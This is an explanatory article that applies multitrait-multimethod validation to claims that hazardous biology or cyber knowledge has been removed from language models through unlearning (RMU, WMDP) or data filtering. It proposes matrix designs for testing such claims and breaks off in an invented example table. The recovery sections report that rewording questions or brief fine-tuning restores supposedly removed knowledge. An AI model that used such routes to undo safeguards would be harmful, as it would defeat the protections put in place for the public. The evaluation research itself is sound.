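# Multitrait-multimethod validation of claims that an AI capability has been removed

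## What it means to claim that a model no longer has a capability

Multitrait-multimethod validation is a procedure from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, for checking that a test measures what its users think it measures. An investigator measures several properties, each by several methods, and checks whether the scores depend more on the property or the method. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the procedure in 1959 for tests of people. The same question about tests now comes up when developers and researchers claim that a large language model no longer has a dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. They usually support the claim with a low score on one multiple-choice test.

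To show that a model has lost a capability, a team usually compares its test scores before and after altering it. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, accuracy falls from well over half to close to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options. On a broad test of academic subjects, the score stays about the same. The team concludes that the hazardous knowledge is gone and the rest is intact. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper that proposes a new method, argues this way. On two small models, the method gives lower accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions than an earlier standard method, and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.

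### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test on which most of these claims rest. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark is meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to give researchers a public target for removing it. Because publishing dangerous questions would spread that knowledge, the writers used a proxy. They asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and they removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive.

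In standard scoring, the evaluator presents a question with four options and reads the model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each candidate for the next piece of text. The letter A, B, C or D with the highest logit counts as the answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low test score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, and removal claims depend on this inference. They think a model with a high score may still be safe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

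### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The model before the change is the base model, and the model after it is the unlearned model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

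Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_f is the forget set, the material whose influence should be removed, and D_r is the retain set, the material to keep. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model's behaviour on the forget set changes as intended, the retain loss ℓ_r falls as the model performs well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Minimising this sum guarantees a change in whatever ℓ_f measures, but not that any information is removed from the weights.

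Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f. Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the base model. Representation misalignment methods disturb the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Rejection-based methods train the model to answer questions about the forget set by refusing or saying "I don't know".

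Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, is the most widely used unlearning method that works on activations.

1. Freeze a copy of the base model and choose one early layer, for instance layer 7 in the model Zephyr-7B.
2. Draw a random vector **u** of length one and keep it fixed for the whole run.
3. Feed the model text from the forget set. For biology this consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, for cybersecurity of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at the chosen layer and the vector c·**u**, where the constant c sets how large the activations should become.
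4. Feed it text from the retain set, which is ordinary Wikipedia prose. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the frozen copy.
5. Multiply the retain loss by a weight, add the two losses, and adjust the parameters in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Repeat for a few hundred batches, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

When the input is hazardous text, the later layers now receive oversized, meaningless activations that they have trouble processing. The WMDP questions are not used in the training. Li and colleagues also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget set, because similar text risked reteaching the model the unwanted knowledge.

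| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These percentages, from Li and colleagues, are the standard example of a removal claim. They are near chance, but in biology all three unlearned models score above the range of about 22.6 to 27.4 percent that blind guessing on 1,273 questions would produce nineteen times in twenty. The excess could come from leftover knowledge or from flaws in the questions that make some answers guessable. Li and colleagues wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

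### Filtering before training

The other route to a removal claim is for developers to take documents on the dangerous topic out of the data before training begins, so that the model never learns from them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, distinguish between removing a capability after pretraining and preventing it from developing. They also describe a hybrid, in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the parameters and the developer cuts that part out before release.

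In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used another model to extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their stricter filter removed documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training corpus. A milder filter, for the last phase of training, passed such documents to a small classifier that judged whether their content was actually unwanted. The team trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each and compared them.

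The filtered models had no apparent loss outside biology. On a version of WMDP that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the four options together, they performed at chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a rival technique that alters the model after training lowered scores further. Which safeguard looks stronger therefore depends on the test format. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the ability to use such facts in place, so anyone claiming that "the capability" is gone has to specify whether they mean knowledge of the facts or the ability to use them.

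### Documents and concepts

Removing the influence of particular documents is a different task from removing a concept, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks by which task they test. The TOFU benchmark tests the removal of documents. Experimenters fine-tune a model (train it further) on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget some of these authors. Because nobody else has written about them, the experimenters can train a second model without the texts to be forgotten and use it as the standard. Unlearning has worked if the two models behave alike.

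WMDP concerns a concept. Its forget set is a sample of writing about hazardous biology, and a large model will have been trained on many of the same facts in textbooks, reviews and encyclopedias, or may be able to work them out from ordinary biology. An engineer could therefore remove the influence of every document in the forget set without removing the concept. There is also no existing model to compare against unless someone pays to train a large model on everything except hazardous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A claim about a dangerous capability is always a claim about a concept, so evidence that certain documents no longer influence the model is not enough to support it.

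### Four states behind one low score

A score near 25 percent is compatible with at least four conditions of the model.

*Removal.* The weights no longer hold the information. No way of asking brings it out, and the model would have to learn it afresh.

A capability is *suppressed* when the information is still in the weights but ordinary questioning does not elicit it. Dorna and colleagues note that language models often fail to reproduce facts that their parameters still encode. They cite Doshi and Stickland, who raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold by simply rewording the questions. RMU fits this description at least partly, since further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance.

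A model may have the information and refuse to give it. If the model has to write its answer, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The standard WMDP procedure instead takes whichever of the four answer letters has the highest logit, so the evaluator never sees a refusal. Refusal training may then leave the score high, or it may change the ranking of the letters and lower the score for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

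In *general collapse*, the model has become bad at everything, including hazardous biology. According to Fan and colleagues, this often happens with gradient ascent, the simplest divergence-driven method, which just raises the model's prediction error on the forget set. The retain test is meant to catch collapse but does not always do so. Among the older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, SCRUB lowered the biology score from 63.7 to 43.8 percent and MMLU only moderately, from 58.1 to 51.2, but the score on MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers in a conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU passes this check with a score of 7.10. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, and Zephyr-7B scored 45.8 on the chemistry questions both before and after RMU, so the altered model could still handle the question format.

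The difference between removal and suppression or refusal matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Users may be able to undo suppression or refusal by modifying the model. If the capability had been removed, they would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

### Who makes removal claims, and on what evidence

The plainest claims of removal come from research papers on unlearning, which offer the pair of scores described above as evidence. Companies that release models tend to make weaker claims. In its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI reported that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from GPT-4o. A companion study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that the company cut several biology-related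 datasets by about half. OpenAI did not claim that the knowledge was absent. It supported the release with evidence that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability, even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it as an attacker might. This is a claim about the model's maximum performance, and a model can stay below the threshold while knowing a fair amount.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) is more cautious still, calling the reduction of dangerous capabilities by data curation or later training "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company had just released the open-weight model Inkling. It justified the release by concluding from internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. In a July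 2026 statement, Anthropic described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and wrote that testing should settle whether the risks of such models can be reduced.

Developers of specialised biological models rely more heavily on filtering. The training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The training data of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers also reported that filtering made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse for other proteins. This is better evidence than a description of the filter alone, though it comes from a single kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that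 developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights. Among leading developers of general language models, O'Brien and colleagues found several that mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none that gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much, or how they had judged success.

### Construct, test score and validity

Psychologists distinguish a *test score*, which is the number a tester sees, from a *construct*, which is the unobserved property the tester wants to measure. Intelligence and anxiety are constructs, and so is a language model's knowledge of hazardous biology. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct.

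The idea of construct validity goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers can check some tests against an outside criterion, for example by comparing trainee pilots' scores on an aptitude test with how well they later fly. Anxiety has no such criterion, because every available indicator of it is also imperfect. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that testers set out a theory of how the construct relates to other things they can observe, derive predictions from it, and check them. A failed prediction could be due to a fault in the test, the theory or the experiment. On this view, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

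When an ordinary model scores 75 percent on WMDP, for example, we can reasonably infer that it knows much of the material, because there are few other ways to get so many answers right. A score of 30 percent is weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because a low score has more possible causes. It is weaker still after unlearning, because someone has altered the model specifically to lower such scores. A psychologist would have a similar worry about a memory test taken by someone who could gain from failing it.

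Cronbach and Meehl's approach suggests testing what else should be true if the knowledge is gone. The model should also fail when it has to write out its answers, and the answers should not be recoverable from its internal activations. In further training, it should learn the subject about as slowly as a model that never had the knowledge. It should also be as good at ordinary biology as before. Suppression, refusal and collapse would each cause at least one of these predictions to fail.

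## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and its criteria

Testing each of those predictions requires measuring the same knowledge with a different method, or different knowledge with the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how to put such measurements into one table and what to look for in it.

They start from the point that no test measures a trait alone. Each test is what they call a trait-method unit. Some of its features represent the trait, and others belong to the procedure and could appear in a test of something else. In an anxiety questionnaire, the questions about worrying represent the trait. The agree-or-disagree format belongs to the method, and people who tend to agree with any statement will get high scores however calm they are. Both kinds of feature produce systematic differences between people's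 scores, and the score is invalid to the extent that these differences come from the method. A WMDP score is also a trait-method unit, because it reflects both knowledge of hazardous biology and the procedure of choosing among four lettered options.

If two tests of different traits use the same method and their scores agree closely, the traits may be similar or the shared method may be producing the agreement. To tell which, an investigator needs at least two traits and at least two methods. Campbell and Fiske found that psychologists mostly published only part of this design, measuring either one trait by two methods or several traits by one. The usual evidence for a removal claim is a WMDP score beside an MMLU score. This also covers several traits with one method, since both tests are multiple choice.

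### Layout of the matrix

Each entry in the matrix is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same people, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The investigator gives every test to every person and correlates each test with each of the others. Campbell and Fiske illustrated the matrix with invented data for three traits (A, B and C), each measured by three methods (1, 2 and 3). A2 stands for trait A measured by method 2.

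| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | | | | |
| C2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) | | | |
| A3 | **.56** | .22 | .11 | **.67** | .42 | .33 | (.94) | | |
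| B3 | .23 | **.58** | .12 | .43 | **.66** | .34 | .67 | (.92) | |
| C3 | .11 | .11 | **.45** | .34 | .32 | **.58** | .58 | .60 | (.85) |

The matrix has four kinds of entry:

- The *reliability diagonal*, in parentheses, holds the agreement of each test with itself, for instance when people take it twice. Trait and method are both the same.
- The *validity diagonals*, in bold, hold correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods, such as .57 for A1 and A2.
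- The *heterotrait-monomethod triangles* lie just below the reliabilities and hold correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as .51 for A1 and B1.
- The *heterotrait-heteromethod triangles* lie on either side of each validity diagonal. They hold correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, such as .22 for A1 and B2.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two regions of one continuum. Agreement between measurements is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar, and of validity when they are very different. Giving a model the same multiple-choice questions with the options in a different order would therefore mostly test reliability.

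### The four criteria

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence for convergent validity. In the example they run from .45 to .67.
2. Each validity value should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither trait nor method. A1 and A2 correlate at .57, and A1 correlates with B2 and C2 at only .22 and .11. This may look too obvious to need saying, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it.
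3. A test should correlate more highly with another test of the same trait than with tests of other traits that use its own method. A1 passes narrowly, with .57 and .56 against .51 and .38. A2 fails, because it correlates at .57 and .67 with the other measures of trait A and at .68 with B2.
4. The pattern of relations among the traits should be the same in every triangle. In the example A and B are always the most closely related pair, whether the correlation between them is .68 or .22.

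The last three criteria concern discriminant validity. A test can fail them by correlating too highly with something it was supposed to differ from, even if it agrees well with other measures of its own trait.

The size of the method effect is estimated by comparing two correlations between traits A and B. The correlation is .51 when both traits are tested with method 1, and .22 when A is tested with method 1 and B with method 2. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference of .29 is due to the shared method. If B2 is a much noisier test than B1, the difference is not a good estimate, because noise alone would lower the second correlation.

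Two methods can also overlap with each other. In the block that relates methods 2 and 3, even different traits correlate at .32 to .43, compared with .09 to .22 in the block for methods 1 and 2. This overlap is part of the reason the validity values are also higher in the block for methods 2 and 3. An investigator who looked only at the .67 between A2 and A3 would think it better evidence than the .57 between A1 and A2. Campbell and Fiske concluded that investigators can usually hope only for relative validity, meaning agreement on a trait above the level that shared method produces.

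They require less evidence of convergence than of discrimination. Agreement between two clearly distinct methods meets the minimum for convergence, but researchers can show that a measure is distinct only from the other traits in the matrix, not from every other trait. A test of social poise would easily separate from a test of aesthetic interests, but its designer should also check it against leadership. For unlearning, this means that evidence of undamaged performance covers only the subjects tested, and that the subjects closest to the target provide the most demanding test.

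Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for why two methods fail to agree. Both methods may measure the trait inadequately, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing, so that what people do depends on the particular task. If the people tested hardly differ in a trait, its correlations also shrink for that reason alone.

### The social intelligence test

The George Washington Social Intelligence Test is Campbell and Fiske's classic case of a test that failed for lack of discrimination. Its makers meant it to measure skill in understanding people, as distinct from the general mental ability measured by a companion Mental Alertness Test. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike correlated the parts of the two tests. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of these parts as a matrix with two traits and three methods: memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The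 social intelligence parts for these methods were, respectively, memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states.

| Pair of subtests | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, different methods | .30, .23, .31 | .28 |
| Mental alertness, different methods | .38, .58, .48 | .48 |
| Different traits, same method | .31, .48, .47 | .42 |
| Different traits, different methods | .31, .29, .35, .30, .35, .40 | .33 |

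The three social subtests correlated less with each other than with parts of the mental alertness test, even parts that used a different method. The sense-of-humour subtest, for example, correlated at .40 with vocabulary but at only .30 with memory for names and faces, another social subtest. Given the other correlations, that validity value of .30 gives no reason to think that the social test measured a separate ability, though on its own it might have passed as modest support for social intelligence.

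Campbell and Fiske then swapped the traits and methods in the same data, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. Interpreted this way, comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) had some validity of their own, but memory (.31) did not. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the investigator wants to know. Someone studying how models handle multiple-choice questions could reasonably treat a preference for certain letters as the trait.

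### Method effects in the published matrices

The invented example is cleaner than most real data. Campbell and Fiske collected about a dozen matrices from earlier research and wrote that method variance "usually exceeds the amount of trait variance". In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, so children rated as courteous also tended to be rated as honest and hard-working. The ratings correlated at only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same four traits.

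Method effects also appeared in a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats, using both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at .87, about as high as their retest correlations (.83 and .92). Hunger scores on the wheel correlated at .48 with hunger scores in the box. Anyone with only the wheel data would have concluded that hunger and thirst were nearly the same drive.

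The matrix closest to a test of knowledge covered mechanical and electrical facts, each tested with verbal items and with picture items. The two measures of mechanical knowledge correlated at .61 and the two measures of electrical knowledge at .51, but tests sharing neither subject nor format still correlated at .45 and .49. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed 61 percent of the systematic variance to a general factor, about 21 percent to the form of the items and about 11 percent to the subject. The general factor might reflect real competence, such as workshop experience, or features common to all four tests, including the multiple-choice format, the machine-read answer sheets and people's willingness to try. Campbell and Fiske thought it could not be interpreted without adding traits and methods that differed more.

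Campbell and Fiske's best example came from an assessment of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who were rated on 22 traits by staff, teammates and themselves. Correlations between raters for assertiveness ranged from .46 (teammates and self) to .71 (staff and teammates), though the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own. For "unshakable poise", no correlation exceeded .22. The validity correlations were statistically significant in all three comparisons for 13 of the 22 traits. Campbell and Fiske thought these results were typical of the best that personality ratings could then offer.

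They had not searched the literature exhaustively, so their collection cannot give a reliable average. They said they had not deliberately picked bad examples, and suspected that other validity studies looked better mainly because they reported single values from the validity diagonal.

### Dividing a score into trait, method and error

The four criteria tell an investigator what to compare but not how large a difference is large enough. As Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, record, early critics also objected that the criteria do not separate method effects from random error. From about 1970 researchers turned to confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a specified model of unobserved causes to the correlations. The standard model is

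$$Y_{ik} = \lambda_{T,ik}\,T_i + \lambda_{M,ik}\,M_k + E_{ik}$$

Here Y_ik is a person's score on trait i by method k. T_i is the person's position on the trait, M_k is the person's response to the method, and E_ik is error. The loadings λ_T and λ_M say how strongly the trait and the method affect this score. If all the variables have a variance of one, except the error, and trait, method and error are uncorrelated with each other, the variance of the score is

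$$1 = \lambda_{T,ik}^2 + \lambda_{M,ik}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(E_{ik})$$

If a test has a trait loading of .7 and a method loading of .5, the trait accounts for 49 percent of its variance, the method for 25 percent and error for 26 percent.

An older approach, analysis of variance, arrives at similar shares with nothing but subtraction. Schmitt and Stults work through a study in which five raters (the methods) judged employees on four aspects of performance (the traits). The calculation uses three average correlations:

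- different trait and different rater: .29
- different trait, same rater: .52
- same trait, different rater: .42

Two scores that share neither trait nor rater correlate at .29, so 29 percent of the variance is general, meaning that some employees get better ratings on everything from everyone. Sharing a rater raises the correlation by .52 − .29 = .23, and sharing a trait raises it by .42 − .29 = .13. The remaining 1 − .29 − .23 − .13 = .35 is random error and anything specific to one combination of person, trait and rater. The ratings therefore depend more on who did the rating than on which aspect of performance was rated.

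Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about how to interpret the general 29 percent. It may reflect halo, the tendency of raters to let one overall impression colour every judgement, or some employees may really be better at everything. Schmitt and Stults thought it shortsighted to treat a general factor as error when studying human ability. The same problem arises with language models, since a larger model usually does better in most subjects.

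### Why the factor model often breaks down

The factor model has no separate general factor. It has to explain the .29 by letting the traits correlate with one another, or the methods, or both. If all the loadings on traits are equal, and all the loadings on methods as well, the three averages cannot settle which it is:

| Source of the general .29 | Trait share | Method share | Error share | Correlation among traits | Correlation among methods |
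|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits | 42% | 23% | 35% | .69 | 0 |
| Correlated methods | 13% | 52% | 35% | 0 | .56 |

Both rows reproduce .29, .52 and .42 exactly, as do any number of solutions between them. In the first row, the trait is the largest influence on the ratings, while in the second the rater has four times as much influence as the trait. Statisticians call such a model unidentified because more than one set of values fits the data equally well. Eid's *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* lists this failure under equal loadings among the shortcomings of the full model. The data carry more information when loadings are unequal, but the estimates are still unstable if the differences are small.

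The model also has many unknowns for such a small table. With three traits and three methods, the investigator tries to infer six hidden factors from nine scores. Schmitt and Stults count 42 unknown quantities in the most general version, to be estimated from 45 observed values. The estimation procedure may then fail to converge on an answer, or it may produce an impossible one, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

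Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, measured how often this happens. They fitted the full model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. It gave a proper solution for 24 percent of the real matrices and 22 percent of the simulated ones. It did worst on small matrices with small samples, failing on all of the real ones and 90 percent of the simulated ones. Researchers usually work under roughly these conditions, and Marsh and Bailey cite 21 published matrices with a median sample of 124 people.

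A simpler version, the correlated-uniqueness model, gave proper solutions for 99 and 96 percent. It drops the method factors and lets the leftover parts of two tests' scores correlate when the tests share a method. According to Eid, this puts random error and method effects in the same leftover term, so the model may understate how reliable the tests are. It also cannot represent overlap between methods.

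Even when a solution looks proper, its factors may be mislabelled. Marsh, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, an earlier paper with the same main title, reanalysed a study of 189 people's attitudes to the church. The traits were feelings, behaviour and beliefs, and the methods were four ways of constructing a questionnaire. Marsh added the number of days a year on which people said they went to church. In the full model, attendance correlated more strongly with every method factor than with any trait factor. Quirks of questionnaire construction seem unlikely to predict churchgoing better than attitudes to the church do, so the method factors had probably absorbed much of the attitude itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because the solution was poorly defined and attendance was self-reported. In the correlated-uniqueness model, though, attendance correlated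 with the traits, most strongly with behaviour, as the original researcher had expected.

### Taking one method as the standard

Eid avoids the ambiguity by giving up one method factor. The investigator picks one method as the comparison standard and gives it no method factor of its own. For every other method, the model predicts the error-free score from the error-free score on the same trait by the standard method:

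$$T_{il} = E(T_{il}\mid T_{ik}) + M_{il}$$

T_ik is the error-free score on trait i measured by the standard method k, and T_il is the error-free score on the same trait measured by another method l. The first term on the right is the part of T_il that the standard method predicts. The remainder, M_il, is the method effect. It is a regression residual, so it is uncorrelated with T_ik by construction, which removes the need to assume that trait and method are unrelated. The predictable share of the error-free variance measures convergent validity, and the remaining share measures what is specific to the method.

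If we treat the leftover 35 percent of variance in the performance ratings as random error and one rater as the standard, the trait as that rater sees it accounts for about 27 percent of the variance in the other raters' scores (.42² ÷ .65), and their own method accounts for about 38 percent. These shares differ from both rows of the table above because "trait" now includes whatever is peculiar to the standard rater.

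This suits cases where there is reason to consider one method the best, such as when researchers want to judge questionnaires against direct observation. It is less suitable where there is no such method. If researchers made multiple choice the standard for hazardous knowledge, a weakness specific to multiple-choice questions would appear in the statistical model as a lack of knowledge.

### Returning to the original comparisons

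Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue for returning to Campbell and Fiske's own comparisons with better statistics. In their framework, researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several items and estimate the correlations between the underlying factors, which removes random error. They then test each criterion as a difference between correlations, with a standard error. They also give traits and methods equal standing, since the second dimension may be a school subject, an occasion or an observer that is interesting in its own right. Estimation rarely fails, because the model only has to link each item to its own factor.

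Marsh and colleagues applied this to 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. They measured five traits, such as self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), in each of five school subjects, which took the place of methods. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at .51 with self-concept in physics. Its correlation with a different trait, extrinsic motivation, was only .20 for motivation to learn physics and .35 for motivation to learn mathematics. These are .31 and .16 lower than .51, and both differences are many times their standard errors of .012 and .015.

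The results across the whole matrix were weaker. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged .43, compared with .15 when both trait and subject differed. The same-trait correlations exceeded those between different traits in the same subject by only .04 on average, a small difference, though statistically significant with this many students.

Achievement scores in any two of the five subjects correlated at .68 to .82, and the highest correlation was between biology and earth science. Marsh and colleagues say the achievement measures have weak discriminant validity. If tests of biology and earth science can barely be separated among thousands of students, a test of hazardous biology may be hard to separate from a test of ordinary biology among models trained on much the same text.

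The framework also shows interactions, where a method's effect differs between traits. Marsh and colleagues subtract average correlations, as in the rating example, and assign 15 percent of the variance to general differences between students, 28 percent to traits, 24 percent to subjects and 33 percent to particular combinations of trait and subject. These correlations already exclude random error, so the 33 percent is not noise. The usual factor models add a trait effect to a method effect, so they cannot represent such combinations. This would matter if, for example, changing the question format lowered a model's score in one subject but not in another.

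Marsh and colleagues require at least two traits and two methods, and they prefer three or more of each, with at least three items for every combination. They also suggest a sample of more than 200, but warn that no fixed rule suits every study. In a matrix that correlates scores across language models, each model counts as one case.

### How large method effects usually are

Cote and Buckley (1987), in *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance*, pooled 70 published data sets and found that traits accounted for less than half the variance in the average measure. Later writers usually quote their averages as about 42 percent trait, 26 percent method and 32 percent random error.

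These shares help explain why researchers disagree about how much harm method variance does. A shared method raises the correlation between two tests, while random error lowers it. If two tests have the average shares and respond to their common method in the same way, the observed correlation is .42 times the true correlation between the traits, plus .26. Two unrelated traits would then appear to correlate at .26, and two identical traits at only .68. At a true correlation of about .45, the two distortions cancel and the observed correlation is accurate. Method variance is therefore most misleading when the traits are really separate, which is what an investigator looking for discriminant validity hopes to find.

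The averages also depend on the factor models that produced them. If method factors can absorb trait variance, as in Marsh's church example, the 26 percent may be too high. Leaving method factors out can cause the opposite error. Replication Index, a blog on the credibility of psychological research, reanalysed data on the race version of the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. A 2018 article had modelled this test without systematic method effects. Adding a method factor improved the fit and cut the estimated share of valid variance from 43 to 22 percent.

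Analysts have disagreed even about Campbell and Fiske's own best example. Schmitt and Stults report that analysts using different statistical methods on five traits from the clinical trainees' ratings found either four or five distinct traits, and that those who found four disagreed about which trait was doubtful. Across their review, the methods gave the same result when a matrix clearly met or clearly failed the original criteria, but different results for the matrices in between.

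## Designing a matrix that can support a claim of absence

Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to study individual differences, meaning which people have more of a trait and which have less. A removal claim is that a single model knows little or nothing about a subject. Correlations cannot show whether this is true, because they stay the same when the same amount is added to every score. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of two heart rate measures that correlate perfectly even though one is accurate and the other always reads 10 beats per minute too high.

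Two tests of hazardous knowledge can differ in the same way. Suppose an engineer saves five checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of unlearning, and tests each by two methods. These invented scores are the percentage of answers the model seems to know, after a correction for guessing:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
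| Written answers | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |

The multiple-choice and written scores have a correlation of exactly 1, but they differ by 20 points at every checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, the multiple-choice test indicates that all the knowledge is gone, while the written test indicates that a fifth remains. Medical researchers who compare instruments usually calculate limits of agreement, which *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* gives as the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences. Here the difference never varies, so both limits are 20 points and the disagreement is obvious. A matrix for a removal claim therefore needs correlations, to check that the tests respond to the right knowledge, and a separate test of how much knowledge remains.

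### Traits, subjects and methods

The traits should include the target, such as hazardous biology; at least one adjacent subject, such as ordinary microbiology, to test discrimination; and a general subject, such as law or history, to detect collapse.

The investigator can use different models, checkpoints of one model, or test questions in place of people. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) ranks models on each of fifty-six benchmarks and tests whether benchmarks of the same concept produce more similar rankings than benchmarks of different concepts. Ordinary models are less suited to studying unlearning because they differ in general ability as well as in the target capability. Checkpoints from one base model differ mainly in how much unlearning they have had, so comparing them bears more directly on a removal claim.

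Computing correlations across questions requires only one model. If 30 percent of the hazardous facts survive, and two methods agree on which ones, both are probably measuring stored facts. But each question tests only one trait, such as hazardous biology or history, so the design can't produce correlations between traits and gives evidence only of convergence. It also fails when the knowledge is completely gone, because the few correct answers are then lucky guesses and won't match across methods.

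"Method" covers two separate choices: how the investigator elicits the knowledge and how the investigator scores the response. Elicitation may mean asking a plain question, rewording it, asking after further training, or reading the model's activations. Scoring may mean taking the option letter with the highest logit, grading a written answer, or recording the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Most combinations are possible, so the two choices cross:

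| Elicitation | Scored by option letter | Scored by written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| Question after brief further training | Method 3 | Method 4 |

Researchers who fine-tune an unlearned model and then give it WMDP again move from method 1 to method 3, which changes the elicitation but keeps the scoring. If the questions contain clues that make answers guessable, both scores will be too high. If the extra training mostly gets the model used to lettered options again, the second score will rise even if the model has recovered no biology knowledge. Methods 2 and 3 differ in both elicitation and scoring, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between 1 and 3.

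### An invented matrix

All the numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has 40 checkpoints from several unlearning runs, ranging from untouched to heavily unlearned, and measures hazardous biology (H) and ordinary biology (O) by methods 1, 2 and 3.

| | H1 | O1 | H2 | O2 | H3 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | (.93) | | | | | |
| O1 | .55 | (.90) | | | | |
| H2 | **.64** | .30 | (.85) | | | |
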